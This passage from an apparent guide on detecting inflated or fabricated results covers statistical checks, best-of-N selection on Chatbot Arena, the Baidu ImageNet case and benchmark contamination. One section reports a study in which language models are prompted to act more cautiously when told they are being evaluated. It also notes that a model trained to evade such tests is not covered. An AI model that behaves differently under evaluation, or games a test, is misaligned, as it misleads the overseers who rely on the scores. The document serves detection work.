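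All nine articles contained real reporting errors, and the explanations were mundane. Several authors had given the wrong sample size, often because they had excluded people without updating the count. One had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula. Others had copied numbers incorrectly or rounded a figure twice. Brown and Heathers had also misread one of the nine articles, mistaking a composite of several questions for a single question. They do not rule out manipulation in articles whose data they never saw, and they name nobody.

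These results limit how strongly a failed test can indicate deceit. If about half of testable papers contain an impossible value, and most of their authors are honest, then honest authors publish one about half the time. Deceitful authors can do so at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for deceit is at most about 2. For the 16 papers with many impossible values, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 4. The single-run check on GPQA Diamond provides even weaker evidence, almost none about anyone's motives, because seven of the eight scores failed it.

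The true ratio may be below 1, because the granularity test is better at catching careless typing than deliberate inflation. A developer who tests ten versions and publishes the best one reports a real score, which passes every arithmetic test. An invented score also passes if the person who made it up chose one that is possible with 198 questions.

Recalculating the statistics that depend on an average can help rule out a typing error. Brown and Heathers describe two groups of 44 people with averages of 5.36 and 4.77, for which a t-test of the difference gives t = 2.31. If the author accidentally typed 5.63 instead of 5.36, the article would contain an impossible average beside the correct t. If the article also reported t = 3.36, the author must have calculated it from the wrong average, so the error can't have been introduced when typing up the results. When a launch announcement states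 a model's lead over a rival or its average across benchmarks, an investigator can recalculate that figure to see which score went into it. A match with the wrong score doesn't prove deliberate inflation, because a spreadsheet error would also carry through to everything calculated from it.

### Numbers that are possible but too neat

Invented data can be arithmetically possible and still be too even. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) describes two cases that began with only the averages and standard deviations in published psychology papers. The journal version calls them cases of "suspected fraud".

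In one experiment, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat after walking up to a stage, walking down to an orchestra pit, or doing neither. The group averages were far apart, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, assuming that the true spread was identical in all three groups, which makes similar standard deviations more likely. Even so, only 1.3% of the simulations had standard deviations so close together. That alone is not enough to accuse anyone, but when he combined the experiment with two others in the same paper, the figure fell to 15 in 100,000. Other researchers who had run similar studies reported much more varied results. The psychologist behind the paper later resigned (Yong, 2012, *Another psychologist resigns after a data detective’s investigation*).

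The second case concerned Dirk Smeesters, then a professor at Erasmus University Rotterdam. In one of his studies, six groups that were supposed to do badly on a quiz averaged between 9.07 and 9.78 correct answers out of 20. With about 14 people in a group, averages should scatter by roughly 0.75 even if the groups are truly identical. These scattered by 0.24, and the averages of six groups that were supposed to do well were just as close together. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this similar.

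Simonsohn then obtained raw data and found further oddities. In one, the share of round numbers was too low. People asked how much they would pay for something tend to choose round numbers, so well over 20% of their answers are multiples of five. In the data from a Smeesters study about T-shirts, the share was about 20%, as if someone had picked the numbers at random.

Smeesters suggested that he might have miscoded two questions, and that he had dropped inattentive participants. Simonsohn replied that both would make the averages differ more, not less. It is useful to check whether an innocent explanation would move the numbers in the observed direction. Smeesters told DutchNews, in *‘I did not cheat’, says Erasmus professor* (2012), that he had not cheated. A retraction notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Retraction appears for paper by social psychologist Dirk Smeesters* (2012) records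 that he admitted removing data to get a significant result. According to Retraction Watch's *Final report in Smeesters case serves up seven retractions*, the university eventually found misconduct in seven papers. Erasmus Magazine's *Smeesters’ side of the story* reports that he denied fabricating anything and blamed pressure to publish.

The case against Smeesters began with statistics, but The Psychologist reports that the inquiry also found a file on his network drive that should not have existed if he had collected the data as he described. Before reporting his concerns, Simonsohn repeated the analysis on other papers by the same author, because he had noticed the pattern before testing for it. He also compared them with other people's work, asked for raw data, and gave the authors time to respond in private.

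The variance test also works on benchmarks when a developer publishes the score of each run. Suppose that five runs of GPQA Diamond scored 84.8, 85.4, 84.8, 85.4 and 84.8. Each score is possible, but every run has 168 or 169 correct answers, while Wang's estimate of run-to-run noise implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 answers. Five independent runs would all land on the same count or two neighbouring counts only about twice in a thousand tries. Unlike in the Smeesters case, there is an innocent explanation for such similar results, since a harness that saves and reuses the model's answers will produce nearly identical runs. The investigator should ask for the answers and look for text repeated across runs.

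Digit tests need more caution. A common one assumes that the last digits of genuine measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 9. But a single run's score on a 500-item benchmark, reported as a percentage to one decimal place, always ends in an even digit, so the test would wrongly flag honest developers' scores.

### Tables written by AI

Language models are a newer possible source of fabricated results. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 fake papers about language technology, with results tables, and compared them with 1,012 real ones. Three doctoral students who tried to tell real from fake in a sample of the tables did only moderately better than guessing.

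Huang and colleagues' main signal of a fake table is conventional text combined with unusual digits. They feed a table to a language model twice, once with the numbers masked and once with only the digits, and measure how well the model predicts each version. The headings and row labels of fake tables are about as conventional as those of real ones, but the digits are more often unusual for a table of that kind. Fake tables are also too tidy, and detecting this doesn't require a language model. Their values repeat more often, their columns are more often in order, and they use fewer decimal places.

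A classifier trained on these signals ranked a fake paper by GPT-4o above a real one 98.7% of the time. For papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, this fell to 88.3%. The decline is steeper at the strict settings an investigator would need. When set to flag about 5% of real papers, the classifier caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers but only 22% of the GPT-5.2 ones. A GPT-5.2 paper was therefore only about four times as likely to be flagged as a real one. If one paper in a hundred were a GPT-5.2 fake and the rest were real, about 96% of the flagged papers would be real. Today's models are newer than both. Huang and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which papers to read closely, not as standalone evidence.

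The method was also designed for a different problem from most benchmark inflation. It takes the median signal across a paper's tables, so one altered score in an otherwise honest announcement would barely change the result.

### Re-running random pieces

All of these tests work only if the person inventing the data is bad at imitating real data. A study of AI training records found that someone who copies real data avoids this problem. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained small neural networks and recorded statistics at every step. They then simulated a cheat who does only some of the training and fills in the rest of the record with statistics from the genuine part, plus a little noise.

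Three detectors that read only the submitted statistics could not reliably tell fabricated runs from honest ones. They rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. One of them did rate runs trained on corrupted data as more suspicious than honest ones at least 98% of the time on two of the three kinds of network. A developer who publishes a stronger model's genuine scores under a weaker model's name resembles the copying cheat, because the numbers have all the irregularities of real ones.

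Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to repeat a few pieces of the work, chosen at random. The person training the model saves its state at the start and end of each short segment, along with the data used, and posts a digital fingerprint of these records that makes later changes detectable. Only then does a random draw pick k segments. The checker loads the saved starting state of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the saved end state. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the checker always recognises a fabricated one, then

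P(the fabrication escapes) ≤ (1 − s)^k.

If a fraction s of a run is fabricated, each randomly drawn segment has a chance of at most 1 − s of being honest, so the chance that all k draws miss the fabrication is at most (1 − s)^k. With ten draws, this bound is 35% if a tenth of the run is fabricated and 3% if three tenths are. The measured miss rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. The 49% rate came almost entirely from unlucky draws, plus one mostly genuine segment that passed the comparison. A checker needs to draw 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a run that is one-tenth fabricated.

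The guarantee fails if the cheat can see the draws before committing the whole run. The cheats in the experiment made no special effort to defeat re-execution, and the largest network had about 500,000 parameters. Checking the segments took less than two seconds per run, but the full procedure, including the checker's reference run, took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model.

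For a benchmark score, the pieces are items. The developer posts a fingerprint of the complete file of answers and grades, and the investigator then draws items at random. In the earlier example of a faulty grader, 40 of the 340 items marked correct were false passes. An investigator drawing from all 500 items would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass, but only 24 if drawing from the items marked correct.

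Reading and regrading the saved answers will expose a bad grader, but to detect answers that came from another model, the investigator has to run the sampled items again. One failure is weak evidence because answers vary between runs, but ten failures in a row on the same item are stronger evidence. If items vary in difficulty as Wang's estimate implies, a model with a true score of 68% would fail all ten repeats on only about one in 150 of the items it had honestly solved.

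## Looking for selective reporting in many scores

Regrading a random sample of saved answers can expose a faulty grader or an invented score, but not best-of-N selection, because the published score is genuine. Researchers who study p-hacking have the same problem. They see the result an author chose to report and seldom learn how many others the author discarded, so they pool hundreds of results from many studies and look for signs of selection in the whole set.

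### The p-curve, the caliper test and the t-curve

All three tools start from the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. The z in Epoch AI's comparison was a statistic of this kind and had the same significance threshold of 1.96.

The p-curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. If there is no real effect, all p-values are equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones fall below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effects are real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting its effect, about 74% fall below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A curve that rises towards 0.05 fits neither pattern, and suggests that researchers kept trying until they got a p-value below 0.05.

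The caliper test, from a 2008 paper by Gerber and Malhotra, compares the number of results just above a threshold with the number just below it. The usual significance threshold, t = 1.96, is a convention, so without selective reporting, results in a narrow band around it should split about evenly. If 60 of 100 results in the band are above the threshold, chance alone would produce a surplus that large about 3% of the time.

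The t-curve is the histogram of all the t-statistics, significant or not. Researchers examine it for jumps, bumps and slopes steeper than sampling error could produce.

### Selection that leaves no trace

These tests often miss selection. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, shows that in some cases no better test could have found it. The proof starts from a model of honest reporting,

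T = H + Z,

where T is the reported t-statistic, H is the true effect measured in standard errors, and Z is random noise with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). H can vary from study to study in any way. A collection of results has an honest explanation if some distribution of H could have produced it through this equation, whether or not that is what happened. When an honest explanation exists, no valid test based on the t-curve can detect selection more often than it raises false alarms.

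Some kinds of selection leave patterns that honest reporting cannot produce. Suppose researchers run one test, stop if the result is above the threshold, and otherwise run a second test and report the larger result. A result just above the threshold can come from either the first or the second test, but a result just below it is reported only if both tests fell short. If the tests are independent and F is the chance that a single test falls short, the t-curve is (1 + F)/(2F) times as high just above the threshold as just below it. An honest t-curve is a mixture of smooth bell curves and cannot have such a jump, so enough data will always reveal this threshold p-hacking.

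Detecting the jump may take many scores, because its size depends on F, the probability that a single score falls below the threshold. When the true effect lies exactly at the threshold, F is 0.5 and the curve jumps by 50%. When there is no effect and the threshold is 1.96, F is 0.975 and the curve jumps by only 1%.

Now suppose that researchers always run two tests and report the larger result, without looking at any threshold. Let the true effects follow a standard normal distribution, and let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be independent standard normal draws. Then

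reported T = Z₁ (true effect) + max(Z₂, Z₃) (noise after selection).

In another field, researchers run one test each and report it honestly, but the true effects happen to be distributed like the larger of two normal draws. There,

reported T = max(Z₂, Z₃) (true effect) + Z₁ (ordinary noise).

The two sums are the same, so the two fields have identical t-curves. The average true effect is zero in the field with p-hacking and 0.56 standard errors in the field without it, but nobody can tell from the published results which field is which.

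Faridani also proves a more general version. Each researcher runs k tests of the same effect and reports the largest result, and the noise in any two of those tests has correlation ρ. The true effects are the sum of two independent parts, one normal with variance s² and the other with any distribution at all. Selection is undetectable if

s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k).

The proof splits the largest of the k noise terms into their average and the amount by which the largest exceeds that average. With normal noise, the two are independent. The average is itself normal, with variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, and adding the normal part of the true effects brings the variance to s² + ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. If this total is at least 1, a part of it with variance 1 can be treated as the noise of a single honest test, and everything else can be treated as the true effect. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition above.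 For independent tests, the right-hand side is 0.5 when k is 2 and 0.9 when k is 10, and it never reaches 1.

Whether selective reporting can be detected depends on how much the true effects vary. If every true effect is zero and everyone reports the best of eight independent tests, the reported t-statistics have a variance of 0.37. Honestly reported t-statistics always have a variance of at least 1, so the selection is easy to detect. If the true effects instead follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, their variation hides the same selection.

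Even when selective reporting is detectable, finding it takes a large sample. Faridani shows that when true effects cover a range of values and selection affects a share of the n results on the order of 1/√n, no valid test detects the selection more often than it raises false alarms. That share is roughly 0.7% of 20,000 results but 7% of 200. Faridani's test measures how far the observed t-curve is from the nearest curve that could arise without selective reporting. It found distortions in 19,155 t-statistics from 641 economics articles, and none in 17,680 from 5,310 large medical trials. Finding no distortion in a small collection of results is therefore weak evidence that nobody reported selectively.

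### Best-of-N selection in benchmark scores

The same equation describes benchmark scores if H is the average score a model would get over endless repeated runs and Z is its run-to-run noise, both in units of that noise's standard deviation. For scores near 70% on GPQA Diamond, Wang estimates that the noise of a single run is about 2.3 points. Epoch AI's scores for the eight models in its comparison have a standard deviation of about 12 points, roughly five times as much. If the distribution of true scores includes a normal component with a standard deviation of at least 2.3 points, Faridani's condition holds for any number of independent runs. A table in which every developer published its best of ten runs would then look exactly like a table of honest scores from slightly better models. The same is true if only some developers select their best run, because combining two sets of scores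 that honest reporting could produce gives a set that honest reporting could also produce.

Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly. They move in discrete steps, their noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, and the distribution of scores across a wide range of models need not have a smooth normal component. These departures could in principle leave a trace, but it would probably be faint, and a few hundred scores are too few to detect it.

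The size of the inflation is easy to calculate if the number of tries is known. Suppose that a developer runs the same model N times and publishes the highest score. On average,

inflation = run-to-run noise × m(N),

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N standard normal draws. For N = 2, the larger draw equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13, so m(2) is 0.56. The other values come from numerical integration. The table gives the inflation for a model that truly scores 70%, and for a rating on Chatbot Arena after 3,000 votes.

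| Tries (N) | m(N) | GPQA Diamond, single runs | SWE-bench Verified, single runs | Chatbot Arena, 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 14.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. Even the best of 27 runs on GPQA Diamond adds less than Epoch AI's comparison could reliably detect for any single model. Averaging is a strong defence, because a developer who publishes the best of several 16-run averages gains only a quarter as much as one who publishes the best of the same number of single runs, and needs 16 times as many runs to do it.

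### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct contest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose.

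To find the hidden versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, the latter just before the launch of Llama 4. Including the leaderboard for models that read images raised Meta's total to 43. The paper's conference version leaves out Meta's name and says the provider then made one model public, which ranked second.

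A model's answer about its own origin is imperfect evidence. One private model named Amazon as its maker in only three replies and refused to answer in most of the others. Several models that called themselves ChatGPT were experimental systems belonging to the site's operators, and the researchers reassigned them. The researchers also missed part of the traffic, so they consider their counts conservative.

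Singh and colleagues then estimated the advantage in two ways. In a simulation, they drew variants from a family with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the best score. The paper is inconsistent about the result. The 100-point gain from ten variants appears in its summary box, but the body and an appendix report a gain of about 50 points from 20. By the arithmetic above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second.

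They also ran a live experiment in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that the copies were the same. The model is from Cohere, where many of the researchers work. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

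The published margins of error for the identical copies were about ±20 points. If these are 95% intervals, a 17-point gap is 1.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the ratings are noisy, and that a company allowed to keep the better of two identical entries can gain several places. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03).

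LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, that a public policy had covered such tests since March 2024, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It estimated the gain from 50 tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

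In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object on technical grounds that the simulation doesn't separate variants that come top through lucky votes from variants that voters really prefer. They regard helping a company find its best model as part of a benchmark's job, and they say the researchers chose the spread of the variants arbitrarily.

On luck, the two sides are fairly close. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points. That formula is an upper bound, and the exact expected gain is 14.3, against the operators' 11. The larger claims depend on real differences between variants. If the variants' true ratings have standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation ν, then on average

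gain from selection = m(N) × √(σ² + ν²),

and the share of this gain that comes from luck is ν²/(σ² + ν²). Take 27 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with noise of 6.3 points. The winner's published rating would be about 42 points above the family's average, of which 38 points would be real and 4 would disappear with new votes.

The operators are therefore right that most of such a gain isn't a statistical error. Singh and colleagues' concern about fairness remains, because a company with 27 chances will tend to beat an equally good rival that had one. A model that wins more votes on one website also isn't necessarily better in general. The 38 points are real only for the variant that earned them, so if a company releases a different version, the whole gain is inflation. This is why it mattered that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a customised model, as the operators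 said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

LMArena has since changed its rules. In its reply, it planned to mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. The site is now called Arena, and under its policy, last updated in April 2026, any score from anonymous testing is preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. A provider that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

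Providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the policy does not require anyone to publish how many they tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. If votes from before release still count, new votes only gradually remove the luck in the selected variant's score. With 3,000 votes from before release and 2,000 from after, about 60% of that luck would remain.

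The site allowed private testing, so the 27 variants do not show that Meta broke a rule. But an investigator can learn from them how many tries Meta made, which the published ratings could not have shown.

### The Baidu case

In 2015, submission records from the ImageNet image-recognition challenge settled a dispute that the scores alone could not have settled. Teams uploaded their programs' answers to a server, which scored them against hidden labels, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 over that period. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March.

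*Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers thought feedback from the extra submissions could have helped the team tune its system. Each submission showed how a version performed on the hidden test, so a team with four times the allowance could test more versions and build on the ones that did best.

Ren Wu, who led the Baidu team, disagreed. In a statement carried by AIwire (2015), Wu argued that the limit applied to each person. The team's paper had five authors, who could therefore have made about 260 submissions together, and 200 was well within that. Wu admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten submissions a week and called this a mistake.

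Even on Wu's reading, the limit for those five days in March was 20 submissions. Five people making two submissions a week each could make ten a week between them, and five consecutive days can fall in at most two calendar weeks. Five people would also have needed only five accounts. The ambiguous rule may explain the total, but not the burst logged in March.

The log still didn't show what the people involved intended, and the evidence of that came from inside Baidu. According to the South China Morning Post, the company first called the excess an "honest mistake". It later said that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit and that it had dismissed someone it did not name.

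Investigators of a benchmark score should ask for the equivalent records, which are the evaluation logs, the bills for computing time and any leaderboard's submission history. The request should cover every full run of the benchmark, including abandoned ones, with dates and model versions. If the developer picked the best of ten runs of one model on GPQA Diamond, the investigator can also correct the score. A published 74% would become about 70.5%.

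### Bunching just above a rival's score

Without such records, an investigator can still look for selection that depends on a threshold. In AI, the natural threshold is a competitor's published score. A developer that re-runs a benchmark until its model beats that score is doing threshold p-hacking. If enough developers did this, the number of reported scores would jump just above the threshold.

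To run a caliper test, an investigator would collect many announcements, subtract the best rival's score from the developer's own on each benchmark, and count how many differences lie within one point above zero and how many within one point below. If every developer's model is exactly as good as its rival and each developer takes a second try after a loss, the formula for the jump gives 60% of the differences above zero. The investigator would need about 190 differences inside the band for an 80% chance of detecting this imbalance. The test has to leave out ties, which will be common on a small benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, where one question is worth half a point.

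Faridani applied tests like this to economics and medicine. Neither *The Leaderboard Illusion* nor Baack and colleagues' survey of model announcements includes a caliper test of AI scores. Such a test would probably find some innocent bunching, because a company may hold a model back until it really is better than the competition, and may choose which competitors to put in the table. Repeating the count with independent evaluators' scores for the same models would help separate the explanations. A true lead should appear in both sets of scores, while a lead produced by repeated tries should appear only in the developers' own.

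### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A company can also report selectively without altering any score, by publishing only its scores on benchmarks where its model does well. Each figure can be accurate while the announcement as a whole makes the model look better than it is. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks and found that 38.5% appeared in only one model release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements they analysed. Companies had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

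Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern also fits a young field with new benchmarks every month. Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks companies highlighted, and did not test whether companies chose them based on the scores. It may not be possible to tell from the published scores alone, as another of Faridani's examples shows. Suppose that a model's true leads over its rival, in units of noise, follow a standard normal distribution across benchmarks. The company publishes each measured lead with a probability equal to the chance, given that measurement, that the true lead is positive. The published leads will then have exactly the same distribution as honest results from a model that is truly ahead on every benchmark, although this model is really behind on a third of the published benchmarks.

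To test for selective reporting, an investigator can take the benchmarks that the company used for its previous model, have someone independent run the new model and its main rival on all of them, and check whether the company left out the ones where its model lost. Say there were 12 benchmarks, the new announcement shows eight, and the new model loses on four of the 12. If the omissions had nothing to do with the results, the chance that the four missing benchmarks are exactly the four losses is 1 in 495. The chance that at least three of the four are losses is about 7%, which would not be convincing for one release but would be if the pattern recurred in several.

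The company may reply that it dropped a benchmark because it was flawed or because every model now does well on it. The investigator can check whether the company also dropped other benchmarks with the same problem. Companies sometimes keep citing a benchmark after someone finds faults in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the announcements mentioning that benchmark came after this estimate.

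### Shrinkage on re-testing

Luck does not repeat. If a published score is the best of N runs, a fresh average should be lower by about m(N) times the noise, while an honest score should be as likely to rise as to fall. One model is seldom enough to tell the difference, but a developer's whole series of models may be. Assume that the re-runs are numerous enough to have little noise of their own and that they reproduce the developer's conditions. An 80% chance of detecting the fall then takes about

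(2.8 / m(N))²

published scores, each from a single selected run. That is 25 scores if the developer always takes the better of two runs, six for the best of five, four for the best of ten and two for the best of 27.

Developers' scores tend to be higher than outsiders' for reasons unrelated to selection, such as harness settings. Plotting the gap between the two scores against the noise on each benchmark can help separate selection from these other causes. If a developer always publishes the best of ten single runs, the expected gap from selection is about 1.5 times the noise on every benchmark, or 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. It should be close to zero where the developer averaged many runs. There is no particular reason for harness differences to produce this pattern, so an investigator can use the slope of the plot to estimate m(N), and from that the number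 of tries.

On Chatbot Arena, the equivalent check compares a model's rating from votes before its release with its rating from votes afterwards. This works only if the model has not changed. Shifts in the voters, prompts or competing models could also move a single model's rating, so the comparison needs many models, including some that their providers did not test in several variants.

Re-running the same items can miss selective reporting when a developer has picked the best of several model versions rather than the best of several runs of one version. The chosen version may happen to suit those particular 198 questions, and it will then do well on them every time. Its score will drop only when someone tests it on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The Baidu team's extra submissions offered this kind of advantage, since every version was tested on the same hidden images.

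## Testing whether the model had seen the questions

The simplest test for contamination is to give the model new questions of the same kind. A model that saw the original answers in training should do worse on the new questions, while one that worked out its answers should do about as well. Published scores allow only a crude comparison, and the model's answers to each question allow a finer one. An investigator with access to the model's probabilities or training data can look directly for evidence that the model saw the questions.

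### Old questions against new ones

An investigator who has only scores can compare a model's scores on a benchmark that has been public for years with those on one written after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training data. The investigator can also write new questions by the same method as the originals, or reword the originals. Which comparison works depends on what reached the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it, and four of its five types arrive through training.

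| What reached the training data | Example | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself, in any form | A scraped copy, a translation or a paraphrase | Keeping the items private |
| The source behind the item | The published case reports on which a medical question rests | Tracing sources, or writing items that combine several |
| The outcome the item asks about | A forecasting question about an event that happened before the cutoff | Items still unresolved at the cutoff |
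| The pattern | Word problems that follow a familiar template | Changing names and numbers, or generating new items |

In the fifth type of contamination, an agent finds the answers during the test, so the evidence is in its transcript. Keeping a benchmark private prevents only leaks of the items themselves. Angulo and colleagues count paraphrases as leaked items, because nobody could have paraphrased a private item. For closed models, they recommend recording the contamination status as "unknown". They had two coders read 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers. The coders often disagreed, but found no document that addressed all five types.

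Chance matters more here than in a re-run because the old and new items are different questions, so luck in the choice of items no longer cancels out. For a model that scores about 70% on 198 old items and has the same ability on 198 new ones, with 16 runs of each, the comparison can reliably detect only a drop of about 9.4 points or more. Pairing reworded items with the originals lowers this threshold to about 2.3 points if the rewording didn't change the difficulty.

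New items are often harder than old ones, which lowers every model's score, so other models can serve as controls. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, tested their model Soofi S and others on HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021, and LBPP, a newer set that they describe as contamination-aware. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores they report. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), allow for a weak model having fewer points to lose.

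| Model | HumanEval | LBPP | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 73.8 | 31.0 | 42.8 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 1.66 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 67.1 | 32.4 | 34.7 | 1.45 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 1.44 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.9 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 1.44 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 63.0 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 1.28 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 39.3 | 10.7 | 28.6 | 1.69 |
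| Apertus 70B | 30.2 | 6.4 | 23.8 | 1.84 |
| Alia 40B | 23.8 | 8.6 | 15.2 | 1.20 |

Measured in points, Soofi S has the widest gap, 8.7 points wider than the gap for Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model with the same architecture. Measured in log-odds, Apertus 70B has an equally wide gap, although it solves fewer than a third of the HumanEval problems. Whether Soofi S looks suspicious therefore depends on the scale. The Soofi S team found that another benchmark had leaked into the training data, but found no leak of HumanEval.

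Contamination can also raise scores on questions the model has never seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) further trained a version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on half of a benchmark's items and then tested it on both halves. For some benchmarks, the score rose by 20% on both halves. Comparing leaked items with fresh ones from the same benchmark would have missed this.

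The gains usually did not extend to related benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues paired MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, with HumanEval, and a set of murder mysteries with another detective benchmark. An investigator should therefore include a different benchmark of the same skill in the comparison. That benchmark will also differ in difficulty, so the control models are essential.

### Person-fit statistics

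Exam researchers have long looked for cheating in the pattern of a candidate's answers. Someone who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have copied, or may have been careless. Person-fit statistics measure how strange such a pattern is. They rely on item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each candidate from a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version,

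P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)].

The statistic l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means that the response pattern is improbable given the candidate's ability.

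Suppose a benchmark has ten easy items and ten hard ones, and a model of average ability passes each easy item 90% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time. A model that passes nine easy items and one hard one has an l_z of 0. A model that passes five of each has the same score, 10 out of 20, but its l_z is −6.0.

Leaks are harder to detect than this, because they also raise the model's estimated ability. If the first model had seen five of the hard items, it might pass those five and nine easy ones, for a score of 14. A model with that score that had seen none of the items would typically pass all ten easy items and four hard ones. The first model's l_z would then be −2.1, with nearly all of the misfit coming from the one easy item it failed. A model that had seen all 20 items would pass them all, and its results would look like those of a very strong model that had seen none.

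Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried person-fit on language models. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For the person-fit test they used 196 items from HarmBench, where a model passes an item by refusing a harmful request. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every item, and in others only one category of harm or only items containing a trigger phrase. The researchers call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the instruction raised the scores, so it was a form of inflation.

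The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of genuine models. Person-fit caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category (a likelihood ratio of about 9) and 97% of those with a trigger phrase (about 10), but only 35% of the uniformly cautious runs (about 3.5). The uniformly cautious runs also had the largest inflation, a median rise in ability of 1.69 on the θ scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective runs. Comparing a 40-item test with the model's earlier estimated ability caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs.

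These results apply only loosely to contamination. The researchers changed the models' behaviour with prompts, not by leaking items, and they do not claim to catch a model trained to evade the tests. A 10% false-positive rate is also high for screening many models. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag about 17 of the 171 models they used to calibrate it.

A model's item-by-item answers can also identify it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 16 online services to 500 chosen items and matched them with answers they had saved earlier. The method identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. If a developer hands over the answers behind its reported score, an investigator can check whether they differ from the released model's answers more than that model's answers differ between repeated runs. This can reveal that a company published one model's score under another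 model's name.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt used answer patterns to look for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They had every answer that pupils in Chicago's public schools gave on a standardised multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes, and they combined two signals of cheating.

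The first was a large gain in test scores that vanished the next year. Pupils who have really learned something should keep most of it, while pupils whose teacher filled in the answers will fall back. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

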